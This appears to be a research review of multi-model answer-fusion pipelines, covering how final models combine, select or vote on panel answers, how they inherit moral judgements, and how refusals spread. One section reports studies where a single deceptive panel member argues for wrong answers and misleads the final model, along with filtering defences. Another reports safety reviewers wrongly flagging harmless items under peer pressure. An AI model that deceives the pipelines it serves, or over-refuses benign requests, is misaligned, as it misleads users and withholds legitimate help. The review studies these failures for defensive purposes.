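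Final models can also return the right answer when only a minority gave it, although they may need training to do so reliably. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to merge eight solutions to a mathematics problem, rewarding it whenever the merged answer was correct. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of 30 competition problems for the trained version, AggLM, and for the same model prompted without this training.

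| Source of the eight solutions | One solution (%) | Majority vote (%) | Untrained final model (%) | AggLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no extended reasoning | 7.9 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with extended reasoning | 33.0 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, with extended reasoning | 57.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.9 |

The untrained model clearly beat the vote only in the first row, where the majority was rarely right, so overruling it carried little risk. AggLM beat the vote in all three rows, with the largest gains on problems where the most common answer had few votes.

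Training only on problems where the majority was wrong left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 41.7% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoned solutions. Adding half as many examples where the majority was right raised it to 46.5%. The model trained only on wrong majorities may have learned to distrust majorities in general, which would make it replace more right answers with wrong ones.

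Access to the panel's reasoning matters because answers alone can't show whether the majority is mistaken. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves this for voting rules that treat all members and all answers alike. Suppose three of five members answer A and two answer B. The two could be corrupted and A right, or the three could be corrupted and B right. The rule receives the same five answers in both cases, so if it returns A more than half the time, it is usually right in the first case and usually wrong in the second.

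A final model can distinguish the two cases if the arguments for A and B differ in quality. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes doing this by comparing the evidence only where the panel's lines of reasoning diverge.

### Repetition and peer pressure

Showing a model a rival answer twice makes it more likely to abandon its choice, even a correct one. Lee and colleagues first had their judges choose among the restyled solutions, showing each answer once, and then asked them again under four conditions.

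| Second prompt | Wrong choices abandoned (%) | Right choices abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.2 | 11.7 |
| Solutions in reverse order | 48.3 | 14.0 |
| Rival answer shown twice, with an exact copy | 56.2 | 18.9 |
| Rival answer shown twice, with a different solution | 59.8 | 19.1 |

Judges abandoned many wrong choices even when the prompt was unchanged, so repetition doesn't account for most of the 59.8%. The exact copy contained no new argument, yet it raised the figures by 12.0 points for wrong choices and 7.2 points for right ones. A judge that abandoned a wrong choice didn't necessarily move to the right answer, so these percentages aren't correction rates.

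Judges abandoned right choices more often on the problems where their first choices differed, which is where it matters most that a pipeline's final model keeps a right answer. The shares that Lee and colleagues report for those problems imply that judges abandoned about 42% of their right choices when repetition favored the rival, compared with 28% when the prompt stayed the same.

Peer pressure had larger effects in an experiment where models saw other verdicts without any arguments. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), Hu and Qu tested six open models as panel reviewers that labelled content as safe or unsafe. A rule then counted the reviewers' votes, so none of them was a final model. Each reviewer judged an item, read six prewritten lines attributed to other reviewers, such as "My current choice is A", and judged the item again.

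When the invented peers abstained, reviewers wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items on average. When the peers all gave the wrong label, that average rose to 87.5%, and the rate for the six-model majority rose from 43.0% to 100%. For example, all six reviewers initially gave a verdict of "safe" to a question about how to gut a fish, then changed it to "unsafe". A final model that received those six verdicts would be working from a unanimous judgment that resulted from one misleading message.

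Across three of the datasets, reviewers who disagreed with the peers also switched far more often when the peers said "unsafe" (75.3% of the time) than when they said "safe" (16.8%). If final models respond similarly, a panel would find it easier to change their verdict to "unsafe" than to "safe". But the models varied widely, and the largest of the six, Qwen2.5-32B, rarely switched in either direction.

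Whether a wrong panel is unanimous also affects how often a model gives up a right answer. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), Hu showed models how many peers had chosen each option on multiple-choice questions, but not the peers' arguments. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many changes from right to wrong answers as a mixed one. In one case, a model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the reverse after three peers chose it.

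In a layered design such as MoA, a right minority answer in the first layer could disappear before the final model sees it. Hu also let groups of models revise their answers after seeing one another's. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups whose initial answers were mostly right reached a right consensus in 71% to 100% of cases, while groups whose initial answers were mostly wrong did so in no more than 32%.

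### One deceptive panel member

A single panel member that argues for wrong answers can undo most of the benefit of fusion if the final model cannot check that member's claims. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested this with a three-layer MoA pipeline on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The panel members saw the passage, but the final model did not. The honest members also knew the right answer and argued for it without naming it.

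In the most severe case, each panel member saw only part of the passage. Mixtral 8x22B scored 37.9% without a panel and 92.8% as the final model with an honest panel. Replacing one honest member in the second layer with a deceptive one lowered its accuracy to 44.3%. Withholding the deceptive member's answer from the final model raised accuracy by 45 points, even though part of the passage was then missing, so the misleading argument lowered accuracy more than the lost information did.

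The loss was smaller when every panel member could read the whole passage. With Llama 3.1 70B as the final model, one deceptive member lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. When all six members were deceptive, accuracy fell to 8.2%. The same model scored 46.2% with neither the passage nor a panel, so it followed the panel even on many questions it could have answered correctly alone.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a strong deceptive member lowered the pipeline's win rate on AlpacaEval, where the final model can use its own knowledge. The rate fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, about the level of the final model alone.

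Filtering out panel answers that differed from the rest before the final model read them restored most of the lost performance. This protects against a deceptive minority, but it could also remove a correct minority answer of the kind AggLM learned to recover. The filter makes sense when most of the panel is trustworthy, but it would do harm when most of the models make the same mistake.

Reading the panel's arguments can therefore mislead the final model as well as help it. In Stan and Napoletano's experiments, a persistently wrong member that argued persuasively misled MoA more often than it misled plain voting on one dataset. The researchers propose ignoring the arguments and weighting each member's support for an answer by that member's past accuracy. Support from a member that is wrong more often than right then counts against an answer. About 25 questions with known answers were enough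 to estimate the weights, but the method works only if each member's reliability is stable.

### Stronger models and independent checks

On some tasks, a stronger final model is less affected by a misleading panel. In Wolf and colleagues' reading test, where the panel had the full passage, one deceptive member lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 26.4 points, the 70-billion-parameter version by 9.6, and the 405-billion-parameter version by 7.2. On AlpacaEval, the loss was about the same for all three sizes.

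The final model doesn't have to be stronger than its panel to correct it. AggLM raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.9% on solutions from a model almost five times its size, perhaps because finding an error in a written solution can be easier than solving the problem. Weaker models can also mislead stronger ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that adding a weaker model to a debate sometimes made the result worse than having no debate.

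When one model is much stronger, letting it overrule a weaker panel may be no better than asking it alone. Ma and Zhang replaced a weaker model's majority answer whenever at least five of eight fresh attempts by a stronger model agreed on a different answer. With Qwen3-30B overruling a smaller DeepSeek model, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%, but Qwen3-30B scored 84.0% from those eight attempts alone. The stronger model didn't read the panel's solutions, so it couldn't benefit from them the way Opus 4.8 benefited from cheaper models' research in OpenRouter's tests.

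Ma and Zhang also compared ways for a model to check its own majority answer. Eight fresh attempts by the same model rarely changed the result. When the majority answer was wrong, at least five of the eight repeated the mistake 31% of the time, and in most other cases they didn't agree on any answer. Programs that the model wrote to compute the answer did better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree before replacing the majority answer, they corrected 2.6 answers per 100 questions and didn't make any correct answers wrong.

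Running the programs seems to have helped. In a smaller test, executing one model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output changed no answers. The changed answers involved only five distinct questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Without a check of this kind, a final model has trouble knowing when to resist the panel. Hu points out that a change of answer is harmful exactly when the original was right, so blocking only harmful changes requires knowing which original answers were right. The best available signals, such as the model's confidence, ranked a right answer above a wrong one between 64% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter that caught about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. The reasons models gave for changing their answers did not help distinguish harmful changes from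 helpful ones.

A mistake shared across the panel is especially hard for the final model to reject. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that high agreement on a wrong answer occurs only when most votes go to the same mistake. A final model from the same family as the panel may be prone to that mistake too, in which case its own judgement would seem to confirm the panel's.

The panel's answer is most likely to prevail when several members repeat it, the final model sees few of the reasons behind it, and the final model would struggle with the question alone. When the final model overrules the panel, it is more likely to be right if it has tools. In Hermes Agent, it can run code and read the result before it answers, while in MoA it has to judge the disagreement from the text.

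## Do a fused system's moral and political judgements follow its final model?

A fused system's moral and political judgements may partly follow its final model, but a brief search found no experiment that tests this by swapping the final model while keeping the panel fixed. The closest studies suggest that models combine people's preferences differently even when given the same freedom to do so. Other studies show that groups of models sometimes reach judgements that their members' separate answers don't predict. Neither result shows how far the final model determines the judgements of a pipeline such as Fusion or MoA.

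The inheritance hypothesis is that a fused system answers questions about values as its final model would alone, whatever the panel wrote. A weaker version is that the fused answers are closer to the final model's than to the panel's. If either is true, someone who asks three companies' models about assisted dying may read mostly one model's position. Wang and colleagues found that the final model matters more than the panel for quality, but this doesn't settle the question, because a final model can improve an argument without changing its conclusion.

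### Estimating the final model's weight

Testing inheritance takes the same two swaps as for quality, first of the final model and then of the panel, with saved panel answers to questions on which models disagree. If every answer is a score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), a simple model of the result is

output = w × f + (1 − w) × p

Here f is the score the final model gives alone, p is the average of the panel's scores, and w is the final model's weight. Complete inheritance means w = 1. If w = 0, the output matches the panel's average whichever model writes last.

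Suppose model A scores the statement "a carbon tax is fair" at 2 and model B scores it at 6. Both are on the panel, so p is 4.

| Final model | Its score alone | Panel average | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |

These invented fused scores differ by 2.4 points, while the solo scores differ by 4, so w is 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6. The reverse swap can check this weight. If A writes last for a new panel that averages 6, the formula predicts 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, an increase of 0.8. A very different result would mean a single weight doesn't describe the pipeline.

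Model A influences the 2.8 both by writing last and by supplying half of the panel's average, so its total weight is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. Anyone who compared the fused score only with the two solo scores would credit A with 80% of the result, although writing last accounts for only 60%. The same problem affects any pipeline whose final model is also on its panel.

Swapping final models can't reveal a change that all of them make. If every final model raised the score by half a point, the fused scores would be 3.3 and 5.7, and w would still be 0.6. To detect the change, a researcher also has to compare the fused scores with the panel's. The fused scores average 4, the same as the panel, without the increase and 4.5 with it.

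### When one weight isn't enough

Averages can hide what individual users receive. A formal version of the weighted average is the linear opinion pool, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines as

P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢ Pᵢ(o)

Pᵢ(o) is the probability that agent i assigns to outcome o, and the weights βᵢ add up to 1. One way to draw from this pool is to pick an agent at random according to the weights and then draw from its distribution. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, about four users in five would receive a 2 and the rest a 6. The average is 2.8, but no user receives an answer close to it. Another pipeline could produce the same average by giving every user an answer that mildly disagrees.

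A single model's answers can vary in this way too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking of the three people produces that cycle, and the models' choices were too inconsistent to be explained by random noise around one ranking.

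Chawla and colleagues instead modelled each choice as coming from one of several rankings, and summarised how many a model used with

k = exp(−Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ)

where πⱼ is the share of choices that come from ranking j. Two equally common rankings give k = 2. On the car dilemmas, k was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For human respondents it was 2.57. The most common human ranking, with 59% of choices, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at their expense. An average over all the choices would describe neither group well.

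Models with similar average rankings can also disagree on some of the rankings behind those averages, as Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B did. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had different averages but shared some rankings. A fused system could therefore match its final model's average score and still answer individual questions differently. Nobody has independently validated the inferred rankings, but a test of whether a fused system inherits its final model's judgements can avoid relying on them by comparing the full spread of answers to each question over repeated runs.

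A final model may not share the values of other models from the same company. In the same study, the average rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, both from Google, had a correlation of only 0.06. The models differ in size as well as generation, so the cause is unclear. Still, a weight measured with one version of a final model may lead to quite different judgements after an upgrade.

The weight may also depend on a model's place in the pipeline. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical model of agents that repeatedly adjust to one another. An agent with a faulty measure of what is good shifts the outcome in proportion to its influence in the network, which can be far more than an equal share of 1/n, so one well-placed agent can determine the outcome of a very large network. A final model is similarly placed because every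 panel answer passes through it. But most fusion pipelines make a single pass, so the theory gives a reason to expect a high w but doesn't predict its size.

### The same opinions, summarised by different models

The closest study to a final-model swap, the Stanford working paper *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), uses human opinions in place of panel answers. Researchers collected opinions from 300 people in the United States on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Eighteen models then summarised sets of 10 to 300 of these opinions. A small model that the researchers had trained on people's ratings scored each summary from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how well it represented an individual opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policy decisions.

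Overall scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Neutrality varied by only about 0.02 between models, compared with 0.05 to 0.1 for the other three qualities. Changing the final model might therefore have little effect on the political slant of a fused answer.

But the neutrality score measures how balanced a summary is, not which way it leans. Two summaries of a tariff debate could receive the same score even if one favoured free trade and the other protection. The scoring model also agreed only moderately with individual human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.48, so it may have missed a subtle slant. Its neutrality ranking of whole models was closer to people's ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, but this covered only five models.

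All the models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The researchers gathered 1,000 further opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether most Americans would disagree with them. Opinions from people who said yes scored lower on representation, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When software picked out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority group doesn't explain the gaps.

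Swapping the final model would not reveal this kind of change. If one model in a panel of five dissents on a moral question, several different final models might all give its position too little space. Replacing one final model with another would then leave the answer much the same, so the final model would appear to have no effect of its own.

The full text of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that the order of the opinions made no meaningful difference to the summaries, although the abstract on Stanford's page lists order as a source of bias. A fusion pipeline may still be sensitive to order, because its final model reads a few long answers rather than dozens of short opinions.

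Models differed more clearly when they could decide how to balance people's preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examined models' recommendations for groups whose members want different things, and compared them with the results of two fixed rules, ADD and LMS. When they could choose the method, Claude and Qwen shifted towards the results of ADD in both experiments. GPT shifted away from them in the first and changed little in the second.

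When the researchers specified the rule, every model picked the correct winner on every trial, so the models differed in how they used their discretion, not in their ability to apply a rule. How to balance conflicting preferences is partly a question of fairness, so these differences are the best available sign that a new final model could change a value judgement. However, the results also depended on how the task was presented, and the researchers warn against treating them as fixed policies of each model.

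A rule for handling moral disagreement might also reduce the final model's influence in a fusion pipeline. MoA's prompt calls for a critical synthesis but contains no such rule. A prompt could instead require the final model to report each position and the number of panel models that took it. The final model would still choose the wording, but it would have less freedom to settle the question.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system in which models representing individual lawmakers state positions tied to the lawmakers' recorded votes, and a mediator model combines these into a party statement. The design assumes that the mediator adds no political position of its own. Because the recorded votes fix the inputs, a researcher could test this assumption by replacing the mediator and checking whether the party's statement changes. The lawmaker models also review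 the draft and identify anything to preserve, add or correct, which could limit the mediator's influence. Neither MoA nor Fusion gives its panel this opportunity.

### Do models return to the answers they give alone?

Evidence for inheritance would be stronger if models tended to return to their usual answers after reading balanced arguments. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Deliberative Illusion*, using groups of copies of the same model. They used 710 moral disputes from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed, such as whether a woman would be wrong not to remind her boyfriend again to renew his passport if he would then miss their holiday. They also used 1,044 questions from news articles.

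Each agent received some of the relevant facts and an assigned yes or no position, and the agents then discussed the question for three rounds. Wan and colleagues compared the final majority position with the answer the same model gave directly after reading the full background. The table shows how often the two matched. The ranges cover three arrangements that differed in which agents could read one another's messages.

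| Model in every role | Moral disputes (%) | News questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3–75.6 | 73.1–75.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6–70.6 | 58.7–65.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.6–69.3 | 69.6–73.1 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion often moves a group towards the position its underlying model already favours. The same effect could occur when a final model reads conflicting answers from a panel, which would support the weaker version of inheritance. The effect is far from complete, since even the GPT-4.1 groups differed from the model's direct answer about a quarter of the time.

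Some of the agreement could also be coincidence. If a model's direct answer is "yes" on 70% of questions and the group's majority is "yes" on an unrelated 70%, the two will match 58% of the time. The direct answers and the discussions drew on the same facts, which could also lead different models to the same conclusion. Comparing the GPT groups with Gemini's direct answers would help separate a model's own tendency from what most models would say.

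Wan and colleagues also found that groups of GPT-4.1 agents stayed much more divided when told to give strong priority to their original positions than under the standard prompt. A final model told to preserve disagreement might likewise lean less towards its own answer, but the experiment didn't test this because it changed only the group members' instructions.

During discussion, the groups also stopped mentioning many facts that might have changed an agent's position. By the end, they had dropped 22% to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the issue. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents' coverage of these facts fell by 68 percentage points in full discussion, but by only 19 when the agents revised for three rounds without reading one another's messages.

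In one study, a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 60% of the important news facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 36%. The study doesn't report whether the mixed group's positions followed any one of its models. But if a layered pipeline loses facts in the same way, its final model will have fewer facts that could change its usual answer. A mixed panel could then make the system follow the final model's usual judgements less closely, just by preserving more facts.

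None of these groups had a final model. In a separate test of moral questions with clear answers, Wan and colleagues used a majority vote to avoid the biases of a model that summarises the discussion. Their results therefore describe a tendency within the panel. Adding a final model from another company would show whether its own tendency replaces the panel's.

### Groups that move beyond their members

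A weighted average of solo scores always lies between the lowest and highest scores. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) found signs that groups of models can move towards more extreme moral positions. They gave 90 statements to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. Forty were about harming some people for a greater good (instrumental harm), and fifty were about giving equal weight to everyone's welfare. The models scored each statement from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a mixed group, where they took turns for four rounds and could read all earlier messages.

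If the group had averaged its members' judgements, its scores should have resembled the combined solo scores. Erisken and colleagues tested this with the original statements and with reversed versions. One original statement endorsed causing extreme pain in an experiment that would guarantee a painkiller for millions, while its reversed version endorsed letting the millions suffer instead. They also reversed the answer scale for the reversed versions, so a consistent model would give the same number both times.

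In the table, r is the size of the difference, with 0 meaning none. The last column, derived from the published test statistics, gives the probability that a random score from the higher-scoring set exceeds a random score from the other set, with ties counting as half.

| Statements | r | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, original | 0.42 | 76 |
| Harm, reversed | 0.00 | 50 |
| Equal welfare, original | 0.15 | 59 |
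| Equal welfare, reversed | 0.11 | 56 |

Three of the four differences are statistically significant, but each test used thousands of scores, so even small differences would be. Only the first difference is large. Groups of six copies of one model also differed significantly from that model alone in six or seven of twelve comparisons, mostly by very little. Erisken and colleagues are right that solo answers don't reliably predict a group's answers, though in their data the solo answers are often a fair approximation.

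The reversed statements make f harder to measure. Most models' scores on harm changed considerably with the wording, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other. If a final model scores 2 on one version and 5 on the other, it has no single solo score to compare with the fused answer. A swap test would need both versions, because a pipeline could appear to follow its final model on one and its panel on the other.

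In one published discussion, a group of models moved outside the range of its starting scores. The question was whether people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. In the first round, all five models that gave a score chose 4, the neutral option. Llama moved to 5 at the start of the second round, and each of the others also gave a 5 in a later round. Any weighted average of 4s is 4, so averaging the starting scores could not have produced a 5. This is only one discussion, and a single model's repeated answers can also vary by a point.

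That discussion had a supervisor, GPT-4o-mini, which summarised the other models' answers for each member and encouraged them to agree. It didn't write the answer, so it was not a final model. In the runs it supervised, the kinds of moral reasoning that members used didn't consistently fall between those of an unsupervised mixed group and those of a group made up only of GPT-4o-mini. This is evidence against the idea that a group simply inherits its supervisor's judgements, although it concerns the members' reasons and not their scores.

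Qwen 2.5 7B supervised other runs. Comparing the groups' scores under the two supervisors would be very similar to the missing test of swapping the final model, but the paper's text doesn't make this comparison.

The final model's weight could also depend on how readily it defers to other models. In groups made up of copies of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed 62.8% of its relevant answers to what its peers had said, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in 0.2%. If this difference carried over to fusion, Claude would have a lower w than Gemini as the final model, and the panel's values would count for more. These percentages come from another model's classification of the reasons each model gave, so they may not reflect what changed the answers.

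### Why a solo answer can be a poor guide

The answer a model gives on its own doesn't show how it will respond to other models' answers. Flint, Aiello and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordination game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Agents played in pairs. Each chose one of two words, such as "her" and "his", and gained 100 points if the choices matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. All agents in a population were the same model, and no model summarised the result.

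In populations of 24 agents, interaction strengthened some individual preferences, reversed others, and created preferences where individuals had none. Phi-4 and Qwen populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations settled on "his", although individuals of all four models started with almost the same tendency. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" at first, but populations of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

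Group size changed the strength of the effect. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" agreed on "African" 59.9% of the time with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. Fusion panels rarely have more than six members, so the largest effects have little relevance to them, but some effects appeared in very small groups.

Reversal is possible because an agent makes only its first choice with an empty memory. Its later choices depend on how the model responds to a history of matches and mismatches, and that response can favour a different word. Similarly, f measures how a final model answers when it reads only the question. After reading three conflicting moral arguments, the model might seek a compromise or side with the majority, even if it takes a firm position when answering alone.

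Flint and colleagues measured preferences between words, which they distinguish from human values. Their agents also met many times, whereas the panel members in Fusion and Model Council answer separately and only once. The panel can't develop a new group position before the final model reads its answers, so it is more plausible that the system's judgements follow the final model's than it would be in a long discussion. MoA leaves more room for interaction effects because its panel models rewrite their answers after reading one another's.

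Even a single pass could produce a more extreme answer. A final model that reads three mildly critical answers about a policy might treat their agreement as strong evidence and write a very critical one. This effect would depend on both the panel and the final model, so changing either might remove it. A researcher could test for it by giving the final model one mildly critical answer in one run and three in another.

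### Refusals

None of these studies measured refusals in a fusion pipeline, so these points are only general. Under synthesis, the final model can refuse even when every panel member has answered, because it writes the only text the user receives. The panel cannot block an answer in this way, but it can still influence the result. A refusal that explains its reasons may lead the final model to refuse too, and a full answer may supply material the final model would not have produced alone.

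The panel may also influence the final model more strongly toward caution than toward permissiveness. Hu and Qu's reviewers gave way far more often to peers who called content unsafe than to peers who called it safe. If final models behave the same way, one refusing panel member could make a pipeline more cautious than its final model alone, and one permissive member would have less effect. In that case, a single w couldn't describe both effects.

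The logarithmic opinion pool, an alternative to the linear pool, gives agents an extreme form of this veto. It raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight, then multiplies the results. If any agent with positive weight assigns zero probability to answering, the pooled probability is also zero. In a linear pool, that agent's zero would only remove its own weighted contribution. Real pipelines may follow neither rule, but measuring refusal rates with zero, one, two and three refusing panel members would show which is closer.

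A direct test would give each final model the same borderline requests twice, once with saved panel answers that comply and once with saved refusals. The difference between a model's two refusal rates would measure the panel's effect, and the difference between final models given the same panel answers would measure the final model's effect. Researchers should count partial refusals and warnings separately, because a final model can be cautious without refusing, as Grok was in its advice on journalists' insurance.

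The final models would need identical prompts, and the researcher should record which refusals came from content filters separate from the model. In OpenRouter's tests, such filters blocked seven DRACO tasks for Claude Fable 5. Replacing the final model can also replace the filter, so a change in refusals might come from the provider's filter rather than the model.

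## Does selecting or voting instead of rewriting remove the final model's influence?

Selection removes the final model's influence on the wording but still lets it choose which answer the user reads. Voting can remove its influence completely, but only if ordinary software can count the votes. When the answers are free text, a model usually has to decide which of them agree, and that decision can change the winner.

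### An experiment in which selection beat synthesis

*When Agents Disagree* compared these rules on 42 tasks, six from each of seven categories, including coding, creative writing, ethics and summarization. The main panel was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one arrangement, three outside judges (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model) chose the best answer by comparing the panel's answers in pairs. In another, Claude Sonnet merged the answers into a new one. In a third, the panel members voted for the best answer. Two more arrangements kept the outside judges but changed the panel, bringing the total to 210 runs.

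The three judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A tie counts as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means the pipeline did no better than Opus alone. Because the judges had also selected the answers in some arrangements, two models that had made no selections graded the results again.

| Panel | Final step | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
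| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Outside judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Panel members vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Sonnet synthesizes | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Opus, Gemini, Claude Haiku | Outside judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus three times | Outside judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |

Selection beat synthesis under both sets of judges, but the gap shrank from 63 points to 30 when independent judges did the grading. Part of the gap may come from which model wrote the answers rather than from the method. Selection returned text by Opus, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Sonnet, which ranks below Opus in Anthropic's range, wrote every synthesized answer. Opus might have done much better as the synthesizer, but none of the five arrangements tested this.

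The experiment also shows that the results of selection depend on who selects. With the same three models on the panel, the win rate was 31 points higher when outside judges chose the answer than when the panel members voted. With independent grading, the gap was 10.5 points. The procedures also differed, since only the outside judges compared answers in pairs. Self-preference could also have weakened the panel's vote, because if each member voted for its own answer, the software broke the three-way tie at random.

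The outside judges also scored the selected answers differently. Sonnet gave them a win rate of 0.958 against Opus, while the DeepSeek model gave them only 0.595. A pipeline with just one of these judges might therefore have returned different answers.

### When does a mixed panel help?

*When Agents Disagree* offers a simple model of when selecting from a mixed panel beats using the best model alone. Let M be the average quality of the panel's answers, and O the average quality of the best answer to each question. If the answers that a selector picks have an average quality of Q, its skill is

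s = (Q − M) ÷ (O − M)

A selector that picks at random has s = 0, and one that always finds the best answer has s = 1. Rearranging the formula gives

Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

The alternative is to call the best model several times. The researchers assume that its answers are so alike that selecting among them gains nothing, so the quality stays at that model's average, μ. The mixed panel does better when s × O + (1 − s) × M is greater than μ, which means that s must exceed

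s* = (μ − M) ÷ (O − M)

This threshold lies between 0 and 1 if the best model is better than the panel's average but worse than a perfect choice among the panel's answers.

Suppose three models average 80, 70 and 60 points, so M is 70 and μ is 80. If the best of their three answers averages 86, the threshold is 10 ÷ 16 = 0.625. A selector with a skill of 0.5 would score 78, which is worse than the best model alone, while one with a skill of 0.8 would score 82.8. In a pilot study with eight tasks, the estimated threshold was 0.567, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.65.

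The threshold rises if repeated answers from the best model differ in quality. If the best of three such answers averaged 83 in this example, selection would help the repeated model too, and the mixed panel would need a skill of 10 ÷ 13, or about 0.77. The researchers' assumption fits their data, because the independent judges rated the repeated Opus panel and the single Opus answer as tied in every comparison. It fits web research less well, because two runs of the same model can find different sources.

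The model describes selection better than synthesis. The researchers give synthesis a skill of about zero or below because, they argue, blending dilutes the best answer. But a synthesized answer can score above the best panel answer or below the worst, which a selected answer cannot. In the steel-market case from Standard Council, the panel's scores averaged 69.4, the best was 81.7 and the fused answer scored 88.1, which would be a skill of about 1.5. The insurance answer scored below all three panel answers, so its skill would be negative.

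### Why did Mixture-of-Agents give the opposite result?

Wang and colleagues found that synthesis clearly beat ranking, with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat doing both jobs.

Wang and colleagues' experiment differs from *When Agents Disagree* partly in how good the writer was compared with the panel. They tried six openly available models as the final model, and Qwen did best. It won 61.3% of comparisons after one round of merging, while a ranker that always returned the answer from WizardLM, the strongest panel member, would have won 51.3%. In *When Agents Disagree*, Sonnet had the harder job of improving on answers from models such as Opus and GPT-5.4.

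The grading also favoured selection more in *When Agents Disagree*. Its judges graded answers they had picked themselves, whereas Qwen picked answers for a GPT-4-based evaluator that may have had different preferences. Selection lost 20 points under independent grading, and the match between the judges' picks and their own grading preferences could explain some of that loss, but probably not all of it. The independent judges also called many comparisons ties, which pulls every win rate towards 0.5.

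The selection procedures also differed. In one, a single model, Qwen, ranked the answers, while *When Agents Disagree* combined pairwise comparisons from three judges and randomized the order of the answers, which may have made its selection more accurate.

The prompts may have affected synthesis too. MoA prompts the model for a critical synthesis. *When Agents Disagree* says its synthesis step follows MoA, but describes the result as a blend of elements from each answer. A model trying to use part of every answer is less free to drop a bad one.

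Finally, the tasks differed. AlpacaEval consists of general instructions, while the 42 tasks included long assignments such as designing a software system or writing a story with several narrators. Combining three good stories may not produce a good one, although an extra point can often be added to a factual answer. But task type can't be the whole explanation, because selection beat synthesis in all seven categories, including summarization.

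The two results don't show that either rule is better in general. A fairer test would use one strong model as both selector and synthesizer, give it the same saved answers in both roles, and have independent models or people grade the results.

### When synthesis turns into selection

A final model allowed to write a new answer may copy a panel answer instead. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) reports this on optimization problems where a program can score any solution. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each proposed a solution independently. A final model then received the three solutions with their scores and was told to combine the best ideas into a superior one. The table compares the result with the best proposal.

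| Task | Improved (%) | Copied (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles into a square | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Designing a drug-like molecule | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Erdős overlap problem | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Flat polynomials | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Shortest route through 100 cities | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Shortest route through 50 cities | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Difference bases | 7 | 43 | 50 |

On five of the seven tasks, the final model copied the best proposal in at least 80% of runs. The Erdős problem asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself, so lower scores are better. In one run, Claude proposed a structured pattern that scored 0.490, and GPT-4o proposed a constant function that scored 0.250. GPT-4o gave this kind of trivial solution every time the researchers tested it alone on the problem.

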